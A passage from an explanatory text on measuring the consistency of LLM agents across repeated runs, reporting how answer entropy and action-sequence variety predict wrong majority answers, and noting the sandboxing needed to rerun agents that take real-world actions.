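Different action sequences don't have to conflict. An agent asked where a film's director was born may look up the film first in one run and go straight to the director's page in another. Both runs can give the same correct birthplace. Actions aren't claims, so they can't contradict each other in the sense used here, though the beliefs behind them might. Llama used four or more different sequences on 52% of the questions, and its majority answer was right on nearly three quarters of those.

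Conversely, two runs may open the same documents and draw different conclusions, so it is worth measuring disagreement between final answers separately. The entropy of the answers was the best consistency measure for predicting a wrong majority answer for GPT-5, Claude and Llama, while the number of sequences was best for Gemini. The best measure's AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. In a smaller comparison without Gemini, consistency had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, and the models' stated confidence only 0.48 to 0.55.

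Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% for GPT-5, Claude and Llama, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. A majority vote of three runs added at most two points to any model's accuracy. Mehta's explanation is that a run may not recover from an early wrong action, and that the same agent tends to make the same early mistake.

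Agents also repeat errors across runs. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions and its majority answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so Claude, the more consistent agent, made mistakes that were harder to detect by running it again. Among the hardest questions, however, about 30% of these apparent errors were correct answers graded as wrong because they were written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

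Mehta also ran the agents five times on each of 50 programming tasks. The models ranked in the same order for consistency as before, but success rates were available for only ten of the tasks. The test therefore doesn't show that consistent agents are more often right on programming tasks, where runs are much longer.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe how an agent can save a doubtful intermediate result during a long run and then treat it as settled in later steps. As with single steps of reasoning, resampling only the last step would hide the doubt, so the tester has to rerun the whole task.

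Running an agent several times is simple when it only reads documents, as in Mehta's main experiment. An agent that edits a database or sends emails changes the conditions for the next run, and repeating those actions may cause harm. The tester then has to give each run its own copy of the environment, where no emails are delivered.
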